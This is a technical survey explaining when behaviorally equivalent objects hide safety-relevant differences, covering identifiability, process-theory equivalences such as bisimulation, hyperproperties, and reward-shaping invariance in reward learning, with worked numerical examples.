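# Behavioral equivalence in AI alignment: when treating matching objects as the same hides safety-relevant differences

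## What merging equivalent objects means and when it loses nothing

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Researchers in the field often treat different things as the same. When two models give the same answers on every test, people say they behave the same. A learning algorithm may also settle on either of two candidate descriptions of a goal if both recommend the same actions. Two objects are behaviorally equivalent when a stated set of observations, over a stated range of situations, comes out the same for both. They can still differ in ways that nobody observed, and some of those differences matter for safety.

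The functions p(x) = x and q(x) = x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3) both return 1, 2 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3, because the added product is zero at those inputs. At x = 4 the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so p returns 4 and q returns 10. Someone who tests only the first three inputs must treat p and q as the same function. This loses nothing if the tester wants the sum of the three outputs, which is 6 for both functions, but it loses the answer if the tester wants the output at 4. That output could be any number, because for any constant c the function x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) matches p at the three tested inputs and returns 4 + 6c at x = 4.

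### Why merge at all

Despite that risk, merging is usually necessary. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) describes someone driving to a grocery store, whose plan might consist of three turns and a parking lot. The plan ignores the car's exact position at each intersection, and would be useless if it included it. Every irrelevant yes-or-no detail that a planner keeps doubles the number of situations to consider, so twenty such details multiply it by slightly more than a million.

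Rosas (2026) notes in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* that good control rarely depends on every detail of the environment. He compares a useful abstraction to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some estimate. To estimate a coin's bias, for example, you need the number of heads but not the order of the flips. Merging also reduces the work of checking. Software testers routinely sort inputs into groups that they expect a program to handle alike, then try one input from each group. This is reliable only if the inputs are grouped correctly.

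### Classes, quotients and the test

An equivalence relation is a rule for which objects match, meaning that they count as the same. Every object must match itself; if a matches b, b must match a; and if a matches b and b matches c, a must match c. Any observation produces such a relation. Let f(x) be what an observer sees when the object is x. Then x and y are equivalent when f(x) = f(y). This relation sorts the objects into equivalence classes, which are non-overlapping groups whose members look identical to the observer. The collection of classes is called the quotient. Merging, or taking the quotient, means working with the classes instead of their individual members. An invariant is a property that has the same value for every member of a class. In the algebra example, the sum of the outputs at 1, 2 and 3 is an invariant, but the output at 4 is not.

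"Nearly the same" is not an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of one unit, 1 matches 2 and 2 matches 3, but 1 does not match 3. Merging objects that are merely close therefore requires a measure of distance, and it gives a bound on the error instead of an exact guarantee. Rosas works with this kind of lossy merging. The exact case comes first because it has a simple criterion.

Let f be what the observer sees and g what the observer wants to know. Merging by f is harmless for the question g exactly when, for all objects x and y,

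f(x) = f(y) implies g(x) = g(y).

In other words, all members of a class must give the question the same answer. The proof that this is precisely the condition for computing g after merging takes two lines:

- If some rule h computes the answer from the observation, so that g(x) = h(f(x)) for every x, then f(x) = f(y) gives g(x) = h(f(x)) = h(f(y)) = g(y).
- If the implication holds, define h(v) as g(x) for any x with f(x) = v. The choice of x makes no difference, and g(x) = h(f(x)) for every x.

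Merging can preserve the answers to some questions about what was not observed. Suppose the tester of p and q knows in advance that the unknown function is a polynomial of degree at most three. Then it must have the form x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3). Its output at 0 is −6c and its output at 4 is 4 + 6c. The tester can't determine either output, but they sum to 4 for every c. Merging therefore loses the individual outputs and preserves their sum.

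### Identifiability

Economists and statisticians used this criterion long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Identification*, a reference article, Dufour and Hsiao (2007) call a function of a model's parameters identifiable when it has the same value in all observationally equivalent versions of the model. Their example is a quantity X that follows a bell curve whose mean is the difference μ₁ − μ₂ of two unknown numbers. Observing X can determine the difference but not the two numbers, since 5 and 2 produce the same data as 103 and 100. If the observer also knows that μ₂ = 3μ₁, the difference determines both numbers.

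More data of the same kind would not have helped. Testing p at x = 1 a million more times would not help determine its value at x = 4. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) recounts that Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, distinguished identification problems from the uncertainty left by a small sample. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but an identification problem remains even with infinitely many observations.

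Basse and Bojinov's framework consists of a set of possible objects, a mapping f from each object to "what we know", and a mapping g from each object to "what we are trying to learn". Their framework also shows that whether what we know determines what we are trying to learn can depend on what the observer happens to see. If an instrument reports only the square of a number, a reading of 0 determines the number, but a reading of 4 leaves both 2 and −2 possible. An observer who wants a guarantee before taking the reading needs every possible reading to determine the number.

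The reading of 4 still excludes every number except 2 and −2. Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified, or set identified. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines the identified set as all the values that are observationally equivalent to the true one. Here that set is {2, −2}. An observer who only needs the number's distance from zero has lost nothing.

### States, policies and rewards

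Most of the objects that alignment researchers merge come from the theory of sequential decision-making, whose terms the driver example can illustrate. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, including the car's position, lane and speed and the traffic around it. An *action* is something the decision-maker, or agent, can do in that state, such as braking. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state. On an icy road, braking might stop the car with probability 0.7 and send it into a skid with probability 0.3.

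A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, perhaps −1 for every minute on the road and +50 for arriving. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps in the future counts at γᵗ times its face value, so for γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is the discounted sum

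G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the second, and so on. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and there may be several. The whole package of states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor goes by the name Markov decision process; "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the probabilities of what comes next.

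Chatbots fit the scheme with a small adjustment. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replaces the state with the history of the interaction and treats the system's response as the action. A trained system also has a *training distribution*, the range of situations its developers trained it on and how often each kind came up.

### The test applied to reward functions

Writing a reward function by hand is hard for any realistic task, so researchers often try to infer one from data, such as expert demonstrations or human judgments about which of two trajectories is better. Many different reward functions usually fit the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, used the test above to work out when this is a problem.

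Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If the true reward function is R\*, a reasonable algorithm with unlimited data will find some R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), but the data don't determine which one. An application is a second function g, such as one that takes a reward function and returns an optimal policy. The remaining ambiguity is tolerable for the application when f(R′) = f(R\*) guarantees g(R′) = g(R\*). Skalse and colleagues write this as f ≤ g and call f "no more ambiguous than" g. This relation is called refinement in mathematics, because every equivalence class of f fits inside a single equivalence class of g. It can also be used to compare two data sources. If f refines g but g does not refine f, data from f carry strictly more information about the reward.

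Doubling every reward doubles all returns but keeps their ranking, so the optimal policies stay the same. An observer who sees only optimal policies must therefore merge a reward function R with 2R. This is harmless if the question is which policy is best in this environment. But suppose an overseer plans to deter drivers from running red lights with a fine worth 15 units of reward. Without the fine, a driver who gains 10 by running the light and one who gains 20 both run it, but with the fine, only the first will stop.

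So a method isn't necessarily flawed just because researchers can't use it to recover a unique reward function. Skalse and colleagues make this point, and they work out the equivalence classes for demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of data, so that a practitioner can check whether a data source is sufficient for an intended use. Their results assume unlimited data and people who generate it exactly according to the algorithm's assumptions. Real data sets are finite and people don't follow the formulas, so passing this check shows only that the right answer is available in principle, and an actual algorithm may still miss it.

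### Blind spots are inherited

Processing the observation f(x) further with any rule h cannot separate objects that f has merged, because if f(x) = f(y), then h(f(x)) = h(f(y)). Skalse and colleagues state a general proposition about rewards that if an intermediate object is too ambiguous for an application, then so is everything computed from it.

The algebra takes one line, but people tend to forget it when the processing is sophisticated. Suppose someone fits a smooth curve through the three points that p and q share and uses it to predict the value at 4. The prediction will be the same for both functions, which differ at 4, so it will be wrong for at least one of them. A better statistical method or a cleverer analyst would have the same problem with the same three outputs.

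A different observation does help. Suppose one witness reports whether a die landed odd or even, and another reports whether it landed low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). Neither report can be computed from the other. Together they identify a 2 or a 5, but they don't distinguish 1 from 3 or 4 from 6. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for reward learning, which is that when neither of two data sources refines the other, the combination is strictly less ambiguous than either alone. However, they also note that within a single fixed environment, most of the data sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity. Data from several environments look more promising.

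### Three choices behind "the same behavior"

A claim that two things behave the same depends on which objects are compared, which observations count, and which situations those observations cover. People often leave all three unstated.

The set of objects matters because assumptions can shrink it and remove the ambiguity. Among polynomials of degree at most two, only p(x) = x passes through the three tested points. Choosing p over q because it is much simpler also relies on an assumption, that simple functions are more likely. That assumption may be reasonable, but the three outputs don't support it, so it needs a separate justification and could be wrong.

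Santos-Grueiro allows the record of an AI evaluation to be full transcripts, aggregate scores or some other summary, so whether two systems count as equivalent depends on how much detail the record keeps. Two systems that each pass 90 of 100 test items are equivalent by score, even if one fails on arithmetic and the other on requests for dangerous information. An evaluator can compute the score from the transcripts, so the score hides every difference that the transcripts hide, as well as some that they show.

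Santos-Grueiro defines behavioral equivalence relative to an evaluation regime, meaning a particular finite testing protocol. Two hypotheses about how a system behaves are equivalent under the regime if they predict identical probabilities for everything the regime can record. Outside the regime they may diverge arbitrarily, and arguments about the limits of testing start from this possibility. Lewbel describes a similar restriction in an experiment whose outcome depends on temperature. Unlimited repetitions reveal how the outcome behaves only at temperatures the experimenter can set, which may not include a million degrees.

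Which differences matter also depends on the actions available to the agent. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a driver who plans in short maneuvers such as "make a left turn" must keep track of the current lane, because the turn may fail from the wrong one. A driver with a single reliable skill, "drive to the grocery store", needs to know only roughly where in the city the car is, because the skill handles lanes along the way. Two side-by-side positions in different lanes are therefore the same state for the second driver, but distinct states for the first.

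## Stronger and weaker kinds of behavioral equivalence

Computer scientists have spent decades comparing definitions of "the same behavior", partly because they need to know when one program can replace another. In their field, process theory, a process is the behavior of almost any kind of system. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) gives a machine, a communication protocol and a chess player as examples, and compares eleven definitions by how many processes each treats as the same. The suitable definition depends on the system's environment and on what its user cares about, and van Glabbeek denies that the field's task is to find a single true definition.

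The usual model is a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an action. An arrow labeled *a* from state p to state q means that the system can move from p to q by performing *a*. Several arrows with the same label may leave one state, so the same action can lead to different states. The observer sees the actions but not the states.

### Two machines with the same histories

Two machines each have the buttons "start", "stop" and "continue". On Machine 1, pressing start leads to a state in which both stop and continue work, so the operator can choose either. On Machine 2, pressing start leads to one of two states: one in which only stop works, or one in which only continue works. The operator can't influence which state the machine enters.

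A trace is a finite sequence of actions that a process can perform from its initial state, and two processes are trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces. Machines 1 and 2 are trace equivalent because both have the same four traces: the empty sequence, start, start–stop and start–continue. Any log of a past run from one machine could therefore have come from the other.

Merging the machines doesn't affect the answer to "Can this machine perform stop before start?", because the set of traces determines it. But merging hides the answer to "Once this machine has started, does the stop button always work?", which is yes for Machine 1 and no for Machine 2. De Nicola's *A gentle introduction to Process Algebras* has a similar example with three vending machines that take two coins and deliver coffee or tea. All three have the same traces, but only one lets the customer pick the drink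 after paying. On the others, inserting a coin already determines the drink.

The operator can find the difference by doing more than watching. Van Glabbeek describes the equivalences using imaginary black boxes that give an observer different controls. An observer who sees only a display of the current action can record traces. If the display also goes blank when the process halts, the observer can record complete traces, which end in a halt. Complete traces still don't distinguish Machines 1 and 2, because both halt after start–stop or start–continue and at no other point.

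The observer could also have a switch for each action, with which to block it. If the observer blocks continue and leaves stop free, Machine 1 always performs stop after start, but Machine 2 sometimes gets stuck. Van Glabbeek calls such an observation a failure pair, which consists of a trace and a set of free actions, none of which the process can perform after that trace. Processes are failure equivalent if they have the same failure pairs, which Machines 1 and 2 do not. Lamps that show which actions an idle process is ready for would also reveal the difference.

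### Matching step by step

Bisimulation, which David Park introduced in 1981, compares processes one state at a time. A bisimulation is a relation R between states with two properties. Whenever R relates p to q,

- if p can perform an action *a* and move to p′, then q can perform *a* and move to some q′ such that R relates p′ to q′;
- if q can perform an action *a* and move to q′, then p can perform *a* and move to some p′ such that R relates p′ to q′.

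Two processes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates their initial states. In the encyclopedia entry *Bisimulation*, van Glabbeek (2011) summarizes this as having the same branching structure.

The definition is easier to use when stated as a game. A challenger picks one of the two processes and takes an action in it, and a defender has to take the same action in the other process. The challenger can switch processes before each action. The processes are bisimilar if the defender can always match the challenger's action.

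The challenger wins in two moves on the stop-button machines. She performs start on Machine 2, moving to the state where only continue works. The defender answers with start on Machine 1, which leads to the state where both stop and continue work. The challenger then switches to Machine 1 and performs stop, which the defender can't match on Machine 2.

The challenger needs to be able to switch machines during the game. Compare a sound machine, which can start and then stop, with a faulty one that sometimes reaches a dead state after start, where no button works. If the challenger had to stay on one machine, the defender would win whichever machine that was. Against a challenger on the sound machine, the defender can avoid the dead state and match every move. A challenger on the faulty machine who enters the dead state has no moves left for the defender to match. Van Glabbeek calls processes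 that can imitate each other in this one-sided way simulation equivalent. To expose the fault, the challenger has to enter the dead state, then switch to the sound machine and press stop, which the defender can't match from the dead state.

Bisimilar processes are always trace equivalent, because the defender can answer any sequence one action at a time. Four of the equivalences treat three pairs of processes as follows:

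| Equivalence | Sound and faulty machine | Machines 1 and 2 | Vending machines that fix the drink at the first or at the second coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | merged | merged | merged |
| Complete trace | separate | merged | merged |
| Failure | separate | separate | merged |
| Bisimulation | separate | separate | separate |

These four equivalences can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but van Glabbeek's eleven cannot all be. For example, neither simulation equivalence nor complete trace equivalence is stronger than the other. The sound and faulty machines are simulation equivalent but have different complete traces, while the two vending machines have the same complete traces but are not simulation equivalent.

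Some researchers think bisimulation draws too many distinctions, and De Nicola uses the vending machines as an example. One machine fixes the drink when the first coin goes in, and the other when the second does. They are not bisimilar, but a customer can't choose the drink on either and could never notice the difference. An experiment that would reveal every such difference is also hard to imagine in practice. In the version by Robin Milner, one of the founders of process theory, the observer can copy a machine mid-run and control the "weather", which determines the machine's next state when an action has several possible outcomes. Van Glabbeek agrees with critics who call this unrealistic, and adds that an observer with such powers could learn more than bisimulation captures.

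Failure equivalence is enough for a customer who only wants a drink. But a designer who doesn't yet know which questions will come up has a reason to prefer bisimulation, because later analysis can't recover a distinction that the weaker equivalence ignored.

### The questions that bisimulation preserves

Hennessy and Milner (1985), in *Algebraic laws for nondeterminism and concurrency*, proved a theorem that says which questions have the same answer for all bisimilar processes. It uses a small logic whose formulas describe what a process can do:

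- "true" holds for every process.
- ¬φ holds if φ does not.
- φ ∧ ψ holds if φ and ψ both do.
- ⟨a⟩φ holds if the process can perform *a* and reach a state where φ holds.

For example, the formula ⟨start⟩¬⟨stop⟩true means that the process can start and reach a state in which stop doesn't work. It holds for Machine 2 but not for Machine 1.

The Hennessy–Milner theorem applies to finitely branching processes, in which every reachable state has only finitely many possible next steps. Two such processes are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy exactly the same formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic. Merging bisimilar processes therefore loses no answers to questions the logic can express. If two such processes are not bisimilar, some formula is true of one and false of the other, so merging them loses the answer to at least one question.

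Bisimilar processes satisfy the same formulas, and the proof is by induction on the length of the formula. The main case is ⟨a⟩φ. If ⟨a⟩φ holds for p, then p can perform *a* and reach some p′ where φ holds. Any q bisimilar to p can also perform *a* and reach some q′ bisimilar to p′. Since φ is shorter than ⟨a⟩φ, the induction hypothesis implies that φ holds for q′, so ⟨a⟩φ holds for q. This half of the proof does not use finite branching.

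The converse, that states satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar, requires that each state can reach only finitely many states by any one action. Suppose p and q satisfy the same formulas, and p can perform *a* and reach p′. Let q₁, …, qₙ be all the states that q can reach by performing *a*. If each qᵢ differed from p′ on some formula φᵢ, we could choose φᵢ to hold for p′ and fail for qᵢ, negating it if necessary. Then ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) would hold for p and fail for q, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one qᵢ satisfies the same formulas as p′, and the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is a bisimulation. With infinitely many qᵢ, the combined formula would be infinitely long, which the logic does not allow.

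This gap is serious because two machines can satisfy the same formulas even though only one of them can run forever. Suppose the first machine can choose any whole number on its first step, then takes that many further steps and halts. The second machine has the same options plus one more, which is to run forever. Each formula covers only a fixed number of steps, and within that distance an endless run looks the same as a long enough finite one, so the two machines satisfy the same formulas. They are not bisimilar, because when the challenger picks the endless run, the defender has to commit to a number and eventually runs out of steps.

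Even with finite branching, the logic covers only what the diagram contains. Van Glabbeek's 1990 paper leaves out probability and timing. Suppose the stop button works after 99 starts in 100 on one version of Machine 2, and after 1 start in 100 on another. Both versions have the same diagram, so bisimulation counts them as equivalent. Van Glabbeek, Höfner and Wang point out that diagrams of this kind don't record a system's components either. Suppose one program has two components running side by side, where one keeps adding 1 to y and the other sets x to 1. Another program has a single component that in each round either adds 1 to y or, if it hasn't done so yet, sets x to 1. The two programs have identical diagrams. But if every component that can act eventually gets its turn, x is sure to become 1 only in the program with two components. Researchers can extend the definition to capture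 more detail. For decision problems, a variant of bisimulation also matches rewards and probabilities.

### Replacing one part of a larger system

Engineers often want to swap one component for an equivalent one without checking the whole system again. This is safe only if the equivalence is a congruence, meaning that whenever p and q are equivalent, replacing p with q in any larger system produces an equivalent system.

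Some natural equivalences fail this requirement. Program A sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to x. Program B sets x to 2. Each leaves x equal to 2 when it runs alone, so they are equivalent if we compare only the final contents of memory. When B runs alongside a third program that sets x to 3, the final value is 2 or 3, depending on which program acts last. With A, it can also be 4, because the third program may act between A's two steps. Testing A and B in isolation would not reveal this difference.

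Trace equivalence is a congruence (Katoen and Noll, *Concurrency Theory*, university course, 2019), but it does not preserve deadlocks, which are states in which nothing more can happen. The stop-button machines show both properties if the operator is treated as another component, one that presses start and will then press only stop. Combined with this operator, each machine has the empty trace, start, and start–stop, so the combined systems are trace equivalent, as congruence requires. But the system with Machine 2 can deadlock after start, when the operator presses a stop button that doesn't work. Congruence guarantees only that the combined systems are equivalent in the same sense as their parts, and trace equivalence ignores deadlocks. Bisimilarity is also a congruence, and it does preserve deadlocks.

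Processes are harder to compare when some of their steps are invisible. A coffee machine that takes a coin, grinds beans and pours coffee looks to the customer just like one that takes a coin and pours. De Nicola therefore describes weak versions of the equivalences, which ignore internal steps such as grinding. Under weak bisimilarity, a process can match a visible action with the same action preceded and followed by any number of internal steps.

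Weak bisimilarity ignores internal steps, but it is not a congruence, so two weakly bisimilar components can behave differently when placed in the same larger system. For example, a component that offers *continue* is weakly bisimilar to one that takes an internal step and then offers *continue*. The two differ once *stop* is added as an alternative to each, so that whichever option moves first rules out the other. The first system offers both buttons until someone presses one. The second can take its internal step before anyone presses anything, which disables the stop button and leaves only *continue*. RWTH Aachen's *Concurrency Theory* (2019) gives the standard repair, observation congruence, which requires a process to match an initial internal step with an internal step of its own.

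### Permitted runs that leak a secret

Programmers often start from a specification that leaves several possibilities open and then narrow it down. A program refines a specification if the specification permits every history of the program. The program may have fewer histories than the specification permits, so refinement is a one-way relation, not an equivalence. It still leads people to group different programs together, because anyone who checks runs one at a time against the specification treats all programs that pass as equally acceptable.

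A specification might permit a program to output 0 or 1 whatever the value of a secret bit. The permitted histories, written as (secret, output), are then (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Someone who sees the output of a system with all four histories can't deduce the secret, since either value is compatible with either output. A program that always prints the secret has only the histories (0,0) and (1,1). Both are permitted, so the program refines the specification, but it reveals the secret every time. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox.

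*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses an example of this kind to explain why many security policies aren't properties in the usual sense. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces belong to that set. Any system with only some of that system's traces then satisfies it too. But the policy "the possible outputs do not depend on the secret" can't be a trace property, because the system with all four histories satisfies it and the system with only two of them does not. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of the members. Limits on averages can be hyperproperties too. Whether the mean response time over all executions stays below one second depends on all the executions together, so one slow execution isn't enough to show that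 the limit is exceeded.

The error is to infer a property of the whole set of traces from the fact that each trace is allowed. Trace equivalence does not cause this error, because trace-equivalent systems have the same set of traces and so satisfy the same hyperproperties.

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty if every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable. One such hyperproperty is observational determinism, which requires runs that start out looking the same to a public observer to keep looking the same. Two runs are enough to show that the program that prints the secret violates this policy, because they look the same at first and then produce different public outputs. When two runs are always enough to show a violation of a policy, an analyst can run two copies of a system side by side with different secrets and check the pair as if it were a single system. Clarkson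 and Schneider prove that the same method works with k copies when k runs are always enough.

Observational determinism also rejects the harmless system with all four histories, because its output varies. A policy that tolerates this variation has to require certain runs to be possible, and no finite set of tests can prove that a run is impossible. Even if a program has printed the secret a thousand times, the run with the other output might still come next. Clarkson and Schneider prove that, for a whole family of such policies, any finite set of observed runs could belong to some system that satisfies the policy. In practice, it helps if the specification includes probabilities. If it called for a fair coin flip, the output would match the secret ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, so an auditor who saw this would have good reason to be suspicious. The auditor couldn't calculate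 that probability from a specification that lists only what is possible.

### An unstable state that the output never shows

In all of these examples, a stricter equivalence or a look at several runs together reveals the difference. Neither helps if the observations leave out the variable that matters. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has simple examples. Let a system have two internal quantities, x₁ and x₂, and let an operator supply an input u. With a prime for the rate of change over time, the system follows

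x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = x₂

and its only output is x₁. If the operator holds u at 1 and x₁ starts at 0, then x₁ equals 1 − e⁻ᵗ at time t. By time 10 the gauge reads 0.99995 and seems to have settled.

Meanwhile x₂ grows in proportion to its own size, so x₂(t) = x₂(0)eᵗ. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 0.15 at time 5, 22 at time 10 and about 485,000 at time 20. The equation for x₁ does not contain x₂, so x₂ does not affect the output. Trying other inputs doesn't help, because u has no effect on x₂ either.

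Bisimulation also merges these states if its labels record only inputs and outputs. We can relate any two states that have the same x₁. Under the same input, their x₁ values stay equal, so each state can match the other forever, even if x₂ is 0 in one and enormous in the other. An engineer can therefore delete x₂ from the model and still predict the gauge without error. But if x₂ is the vibration of a part that breaks at 20, the simplified model can't be used to predict the break, which happens just before time 10. A different gauge that showed x₁ plus one percent of x₂ would help, because it would read about 0.2 too high by then.

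## Reward functions that shaping leaves equivalent

An agent's goal can be hard to observe. Some reward functions that lead to the same actions differ only in when they give reward. One might give a delivery robot 10 points on arrival, while another spreads points along the route.

Developers often move rewards around in this way on purpose. A robot that earns nothing until it reaches its goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so developers add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. But a careless bonus changes the task. If an agent riding a bicycle earns a bonus for every move toward its destination and loses nothing for moving away, it can ride in circles and collect the bonus forever.

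### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus without this problem. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward function R with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

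Along a trajectory through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute this much to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, so if the potential is bounded, the return of the whole trajectory is

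G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The constant Φ(s₀) depends only on the agent's starting state. All policies face the same starting states, so their expected returns all change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can choose between two paths of two steps each. Path A gives rewards of 0 and then 10, and path B gives rewards of 5 and then 0. Suppose also that A's middle state has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0.

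| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, original | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Path B, original | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Path A, shaped | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 9 |
| Path B, shaped | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The reward on path A now comes early instead of late, but the returns are still 9 and 5. If the starting state also had a potential of 3, the first step on each path would give 3 less reward, and the returns would be 6 and 2, which still differ by 4.

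In a task that ends, the final states need a potential of zero. If B's final state had a potential of 10, B's second step would give a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, its return would be 5 + 0.9 × 9 = 13.1, and B would rank above A. The potential can otherwise be anything. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, the ranking of policies stays the same even if the potential doesn't reflect which states are good.

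In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step, which adds 10 to every return. An agent can earn a positive shaping reward on every step of a loop, but it would earn the same total on any other path. In a task that ends, a bonus of 1 per step favors policies that take longer. It is not potential shaping, because the potential must be zero at final states.

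Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens without the cancellation. Their agents had to cross a small grid by finding the one gap in a wall or in a line of lava. One group received a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. Moving back and forth between two neighboring squares earned these agents about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents in this group learned the task. Most of the agents that received the same distance signal in the form of potential shaping learned it.

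Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes. If the term added to a reward is not potential shaping, then for some reward function and some dynamics, none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. A developer who doesn't know the dynamics can therefore rely only on potential shaping to preserve optimal policies.

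### Other changes that can go unnoticed

Once the dynamics are known, more changes to the reward function leave behavior the same. Skalse and colleagues catalogue these changes in their 2023 paper.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like the doubling discussed earlier.

**Redistribution** moves reward among the states an action might lead to without changing the action's expected reward. On the icy road from the driving example, braking stops the car with probability 0.7 and causes a skid with probability 0.3. Suppose the reward is 1 for stopping and −9 for skidding. The expected reward for braking is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. A reward function that gives −5 for stopping and +5 for skidding has the same expected reward, 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 5 = −2. Every policy has the same expected return under both functions, so merging by expected return puts a reward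 function that penalizes skids in the same class as one that rewards them.

**Optimality-preserving changes** keep the same actions optimal but can change everything else. Changing R₁ to R₂ preserves optimality if there is a function Ψ on states such that the expected value of R₂(s,a,S′) + γΨ(S′) equals Ψ(s) when action a is optimal in s under R₁, and is smaller otherwise. S′ is the random next state, and Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under R₂. Potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution all satisfy this condition, but so do much cruder changes. If the reward for path B were 1 or −1,000 instead of 5, path A would still be the best choice.

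**Free changes** alter the reward on transitions that never happen. A transition is impossible if the action can't lead to that next state, and unreachable if the agent can't get to it from any permitted starting state. Changing the reward on impossible transitions is a form of redistribution, because those transitions have probability zero and so don't affect the average reward.

### What each kind of data determines

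Each source of data about a reward function leaves some of these changes undetected, even with unlimited data. The table lists Skalse and colleagues' results for a fixed environment. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, and a whole trajectory begins in a starting state and continues forever.

| Data source | Changes to the reward that it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Optimality-preserving changes |
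| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at all starting states; changes on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes on impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes on unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; changes on impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero at zero |
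| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; positive scaling; changes on unreachable transitions |

A noisily rational agent usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the difference in return between that action and the best one, and β measures how reliable the agent is. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same and so does the agent's behavior. Scaling the reward changes those differences, which changes how often the agent makes mistakes.

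Noise is helpful in comparisons for the same reason. Suppose someone compares two trajectories and prefers the one with return G₁ over the one with return G₂ with probability

P = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

Solving for the difference gives G₁ − G₂ = ln(P/(1 − P))/β, so the frequency of each answer determines the size of the gap. With β = 0.5, a person would choose path A, with return 9, over path B, with return 5, about 88% of the time. Doubling every reward would raise this to about 98%. A judge who never makes mistakes would choose A every time in both cases, so those choices would show only that A has the higher return.

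This advantage depends heavily on the noise model. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gap, and that the result requires enough repetitions of each comparison to measure P exactly. Recovering the scale of the rewards also requires knowing β, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability the same.

Fragments reveal more than whole trajectories because they stop before the shaping terms have cancelled. In the original example, the first step of path A has a reward of 0 and the first step of path B has a reward of 5, so a judge who sees only those steps prefers B. After shaping, A's first step has a reward of 9 and the judge prefers A. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, also reveals the absolute size of the reward. This assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward within it.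 If someone gives a fragment extra credit for ending in a promising position, an algorithm that makes this assumption may infer the wrong reward function.

Knowing only the order of outcomes may not be enough even to find the best policy. Suppose a policy must choose between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 8 or 0 with equal probability. The sure reward is better because the gamble is worth only 4 on average. If the 8 becomes 20, the three outcomes keep their order, but the gamble is now worth 10 and becomes the better choice. Noiseless comparisons of outcomes are identical in the two cases, but choices between lotteries differ. The judge is indifferent between the sure 5 and a 62.5% chance of 8 in the first case, and between the sure 5 and a 25% chance of 20 in the second.

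Every source in the table except noiseless comparisons of fragments provides enough information to compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data.

### When two reward functions rank every policy alike

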